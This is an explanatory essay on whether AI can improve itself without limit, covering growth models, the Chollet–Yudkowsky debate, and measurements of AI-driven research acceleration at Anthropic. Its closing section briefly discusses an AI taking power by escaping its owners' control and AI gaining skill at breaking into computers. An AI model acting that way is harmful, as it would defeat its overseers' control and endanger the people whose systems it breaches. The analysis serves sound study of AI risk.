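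Nobody knows how many operations a computer would need to match a brain. AI Impacts collects estimates that model the brain at the level of neurons, and they range from $10^{12}$ to $10^{17}$ per second. If these estimates are right, the limit allows between 4,000 and 400 million times as many operations per second as the brain's equivalent, for the same power. If a computer also had to model the brain's proteins, the estimate would rise to about $10^{21}$ and this advantage would disappear. But a computer can use more than the brain's 20 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains.

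Today's chips use far more energy than the minimum set by Landauer's limit. A commenter on Amodei's essay estimated that Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, uses about ten million times that minimum per operation. Engineers might even get below the limit for most of a calculation, because it applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer would undo its intermediate steps instead of erasing them, though it would need more time and memory.

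Physics allows machines that compute vastly more than brains do, but they would not necessarily be vastly more capable at everything, just as the speed of a machine's transistors doesn't determine how fast it thinks. With a million times more computing power, the heirs could try every way of dividing only 20 more objects than before, and the extra power wouldn't help the pinball player find out where the ball started.

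### A ceiling can be high or low

AI Impacts uses three games to show how the gap between human performance and the best possible performance varies. An ordinary child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no intelligence could do better. Even the best possible predictions of a pinball's motion are poor, and people's predictions are not much worse. Perfect play is also the limit in chess, but people are well below it.

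A player with limits can still be far better than everyone else, and chess ratings give an idea of how far. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, the best by any human, while the strongest programs are rated above 3600, according to Stafford in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*. Under the rating formula, a player that far behind would score fewer than two points in a hundred games. The comparison is rough, because programs earn their ratings mostly against each other. In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, the writer offers to bet a lifetime's savings that DeepMind's AlphaZero would win a hundred games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one. Nobody has tried such a match.

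The existence of a ceiling is therefore little evidence of whether people are close to it. Researchers have to study each skill separately to find that out. So far, hacking and engineering probably have a lot of room above human ability, and forecasting elections may have much less. Even where the ceiling is high, greater skill may not be enough for an AI to take over the world, because it would start with far fewer resources than its opponents.

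## Whether AI can improve itself without limit: growth models and measurements

Most forecasts of extremely capable machines assume that AI systems will take over AI research and that progress will then speed up. Good made this argument in 1965. He wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and that it would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

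Good didn't say how much better each machine would be than the one before. Suppose the first machine improves on its makers by 10 points, the next adds 5, the one after that 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, for ever, but the total gain never reaches 20 points.

In 2010 David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, the proportionality thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes it in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) as the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings "proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems". If each machine is 10 per cent better than the last, the fiftieth is over a hundred times as good as the first.

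Nick Bostrom's version, from 2014, is an equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort the next unit of intelligence requires. If both double, progress continues at the same speed. Once an AI does most of the design work, optimization power rises with the AI's intelligence, and progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises at least as fast. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

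### How much depends on one exponent

A simpler equation shows where results like this come from. Let intelligence $I$ start at 1 and grow at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I^{a}$$

with time in years. The exponent $a$ combines two things: how much a smarter AI adds to the research effort, and how much harder each further improvement is to find.

| $a$ | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
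|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 12 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 | 58 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | 2.9 | 1,024 | infinite |
| 2 | infinite | | |

When $a$ is below 1, growth continues but its percentage rate falls. When $a$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and when $a$ is above 1, intelligence becomes infinite on a definite date. The three middle rows are almost the same after one year, so we can't tell from a short record of fast progress which one applies, even though their long-term outcomes are very different.

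Nobody has measured $a$ for intelligence as a whole, and it isn't clear how anyone could without a unit of intelligence. Nothing would actually become infinite, because the system would run short of chips, energy or easy improvements first. Thorstad recalls a well-known model from 1960 that fitted a curve of this kind to the growth of the world's population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The population grew very fast for several decades, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and then its growth slowed. A forecast of an explosion therefore needs an argument that $a$ would stay high while intelligence multiplied many times over, which is a much stronger claim than that it is high now.

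### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Chollet rejected the idea of unlimited self-improvement in a 2017 essay. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces his summary of the argument. Chollet holds that intelligence is situational, because a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He also holds that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation, and that our environment, not the brain, currently limits us. A better brain on its own would therefore achieve little. According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expected intelligence to grow at a steady, linear pace, as he thinks science does.

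MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, answers Chollet almost line by line. Chollet had asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days at the bottom of the sea. Yudkowsky replies that the part of the brain that controls movement may well be too specialised for that, but that people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learned to fly aeroplanes. Chollet had also pointed to children who grow up without human company and never learn to speak. Yudkowsky argues that this shows only that evolution did not favour brains that could develop alone, since children nearly always had company. He compares such brains to wheels, which engineers have built although no animal evolved them.

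Chollet also cited the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky's answer uses a simple rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the rule puts the chance of another head at $(M+1)/(M+N+2)$, which is five-sixths after four heads and no tails. It can adapt to any bias, unlike a rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, but it can never detect that a coin is alternating between heads and tails, as a person will. So in a world with patterns, the person is more general than the adaptive rule, which is more general than the fixed one.

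Yudkowsky's best example against the claim about civilisation is the game of Go. Human masters learn from centuries of recorded games and from stronger players. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and, after three days of playing against itself, was far better than any human. But Chollet's bottleneck was absent, because the whole environment of Go fits inside a computer, which can play out a game and determine the winner without waiting for anything.

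AI research resembles Go more than biology does, because AI experiments, like games of Go, can run on computers. But nobody knows the rules of AI research in advance, and a single experiment can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Chollet's objection is therefore weaker against an AI that improves AI than against one that cures diseases by thought alone, and its strength depends on the supply of computing power.

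### Harder ideas, more researchers

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may reach the human level, but he disputes the growth assumptions. He argues that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim and that Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with a single observation: Turing was somewhat better at design than an average person, and he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. That observation comes from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It is also about a talent for designing machines, and some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but lacked that talent.

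Research usually gets harder as it goes on. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their chips between 1971 and 2014, but by 2014 each unit of research effort achieved only an eighteenth as much as in 1971. Thorstad expects machines to face the same decline, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

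The chip example also supports the view that an explosion is possible. Capacity kept growing exponentially for over forty years because the industry's research effort grew about as fast as the difficulty of improving chips. If AI systems do the research, every improvement in AI adds to the effort without anybody having to train more engineers. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out an explosion. The outcome depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty, that is, whether $a$ is above 1.

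Another of Thorstad's arguments is weaker, because whether progress looks linear or exponential often depends on the scale used. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, and asks for a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. But chess ratings are logarithmic: every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains points steadily improves its odds exponentially. METR's time horizons, published after his article, also grow exponentially, though not every doubling is equally impressive.

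His point about bottlenecks is stronger. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. A tenfold acceleration of AI research would still be an enormous change, but it would be a one-time speedup rather than an intelligence explosion.

### Can thinking replace chips?

The most likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments. In 2024, OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research and development computing power for final training runs, and nearly all the rest for experiments. Suppose the number of automated researchers grew a millionfold while the number of chips stayed the same. If extra thought can partly replace experiments, so that output is the square root of the product of researchers and chips, research would speed up a thousandfold. If thought and experiments are instead like two halves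 of a job that must be done one after the other, more researchers would speed up only one half, and research would at most double in speed.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative cost of researchers and chips to estimate the relationship between the two. Both are among the nine economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the earlier findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as the models do. If methods that work in a small model often fail in a large one, researchers can't learn much from small experiments. Other work suggests that better algorithms bring larger gains at large scale, in which case an AI might invent methods that nobody has enough chips to use.

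Cunningham and colleagues replace the vague exponent with quantities that companies could measure. By a self-sustaining acceleration they mean that AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs, which is less than an infinite explosion. In their basic model, it happens when

$$r \times u \times k > 1$$

- $r$ is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so they set it at 1.
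- $u$ is how much research effort rises when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- $k$ is how much the index rises when algorithms improve. Their estimate of 6.5 means that algorithms three times as efficient add about 7 points.

The process can sustain itself only if those 7 points at least triple the research effort, so that the next tripling of efficiency takes no longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each point must raise research effort by 15 per cent, though the figure is nearer 17 per cent with compounding.

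To estimate the actual gain, they compare two Claude models 16 points apart, one released in February 2025 and the other in 2026. At the start of this period there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain. Even at face value, that is only 9 per cent per point. The gain would have had to be about twelvefold to reach the threshold.

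This estimate is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. In a note on the paper for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also explain why an acceleration might be short-lived. If training has two equally costly steps and AI makes only one cheaper, the total cost can't fall below half of what it was. If a program already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, even perfect code would only double its speed.

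So far, agents working alone seem to find mostly the easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. Even with an agent's help, the easy improvements run out. In the public contest to train a small language model quickly, people made the program 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and The Decoder reports that AI agents have contributed little to that record.

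### What the companies and METR have measured

AI companies' researchers now use AI a great deal. Anthropic said in September that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Such figures measure how much AI the researchers use, which can include work on ideas that lead nowhere.

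Anthropic has also set a more informative threshold, which is met when AI's contribution doubles the speed of progress. In its August risk report, the company said it didn't believe it had reached it, and it invited METR to check. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

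METR's best estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods of analysis give 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gives 1.4. METR's overall judgement is "around twice", and it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

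This may exaggerate the change. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow, as Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* notes, citing METR's own list of caveats. But the result is hard to reconcile with Chollet's expectation of a steady pace, at least for the tasks in the index.

The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives part of the reasoning: hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but couldn't have kept it going this long. But an acceleration alone doesn't show that AI caused it. Epoch AI found that an earlier one, in 2024, coincided with the arrival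 of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. This new method could have sped up progress even if people had done all the research.

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify but says the details would show competitors how to go faster. He agrees with many of the conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a commercial reason to make its progress look fast and a reason to keep its methods secret.

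In the filing for that sale, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the current pace several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

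The extrapolation depends entirely on its condition being true, and one year of doubled speed is compatible with an exponent slightly below or slightly above 1. METR found no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next year, which counts in favour of further acceleration. But CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* also reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, so people still do that work.

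The employees' estimates suggest the same limit. On average, those who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet the company was moving only about twice as fast. The employees may have been wrong, since people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. But both numbers could be right if AI sped up about 55 per cent of the necessary work twelvefold and did not speed up the rest. Even if AI did that 55 per cent instantly, the company would move only about 2.2 times as fast as it would without AI. Further acceleration would require AI to take over more kinds of work. One candidate is checking code, since The Decoder reports that human review has become the new bottleneck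 at Anthropic.

Taken literally, the doubling of reported productivity from about six to twelve would exceed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the newer model were less than about 4.5 index points ahead of Mythos 5. Informal polls are too weak to support that conclusion, especially because staff are only one of the inputs to research. But the reported doubling does show that the spring estimate of 9 per cent is not enough to establish the current situation. A good experiment would give some research teams a new model several months before others and compare what they discover.

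### What a confirmed explosion would show about power

If such experiments established a self-sustaining acceleration, they would show that AI was getting better, faster and faster, at the skills that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that affect the rest of the economy, and show that the narrow ones can accelerate without the broad ones. The feedback requires an AI that is good at making algorithms more efficient, but not one that can negotiate, run a factory or judge what a government will do next. They think any near-term acceleration is more likely to be confined to tasks that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics.

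Scientists' use of AI is already uneven in this way. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* summarises an Anthropic study of 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026. AI and machine-learning researchers make up 1.2 per cent of the world's researchers but accounted for 15.2 per cent of research sessions with Claude's coding tool. Collecting data takes up 28.6 per cent of scientists' working time but only 11.5 per cent of their ordinary Claude sessions. Habit explains some of this, and programmers were bound to adopt a coding tool first, but collecting data also involves physical work, such as taking blood samples, that a better algorithm can't do.

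*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), a philosophical paper, distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance with technology. An intelligence explosion in the laboratory would raise intelligence directly. Techne also requires machines, materials and people who know how to use them, and the speed of construction and trade would limit how quickly these became available until that work was automated too.

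Two kinds of power might come sooner, and one is the ability to break into computers. A program can check whether a break-in worked, and the work requires no factory, so this ability probably belongs to the narrow group of skills. If AI improved at it much faster than before, defenders would have less time to prepare for each new model.

The other is power over rivals. If a company is six months ahead and everyone's progress becomes twice as fast, its competitors are still six months behind, but the gap in capability is twice as large. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small differences in technical skill between companies or countries could lead to large differences in power. At first, whoever controlled the leading systems would hold this power. An AI could take it over only if it escaped that control or its owners gave it authority, and a model of research productivity can't be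 used to estimate how likely either is.

Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress still depended on more chips, residents could slow the leaders down by opposing data centres nearby, even without understanding AI research.
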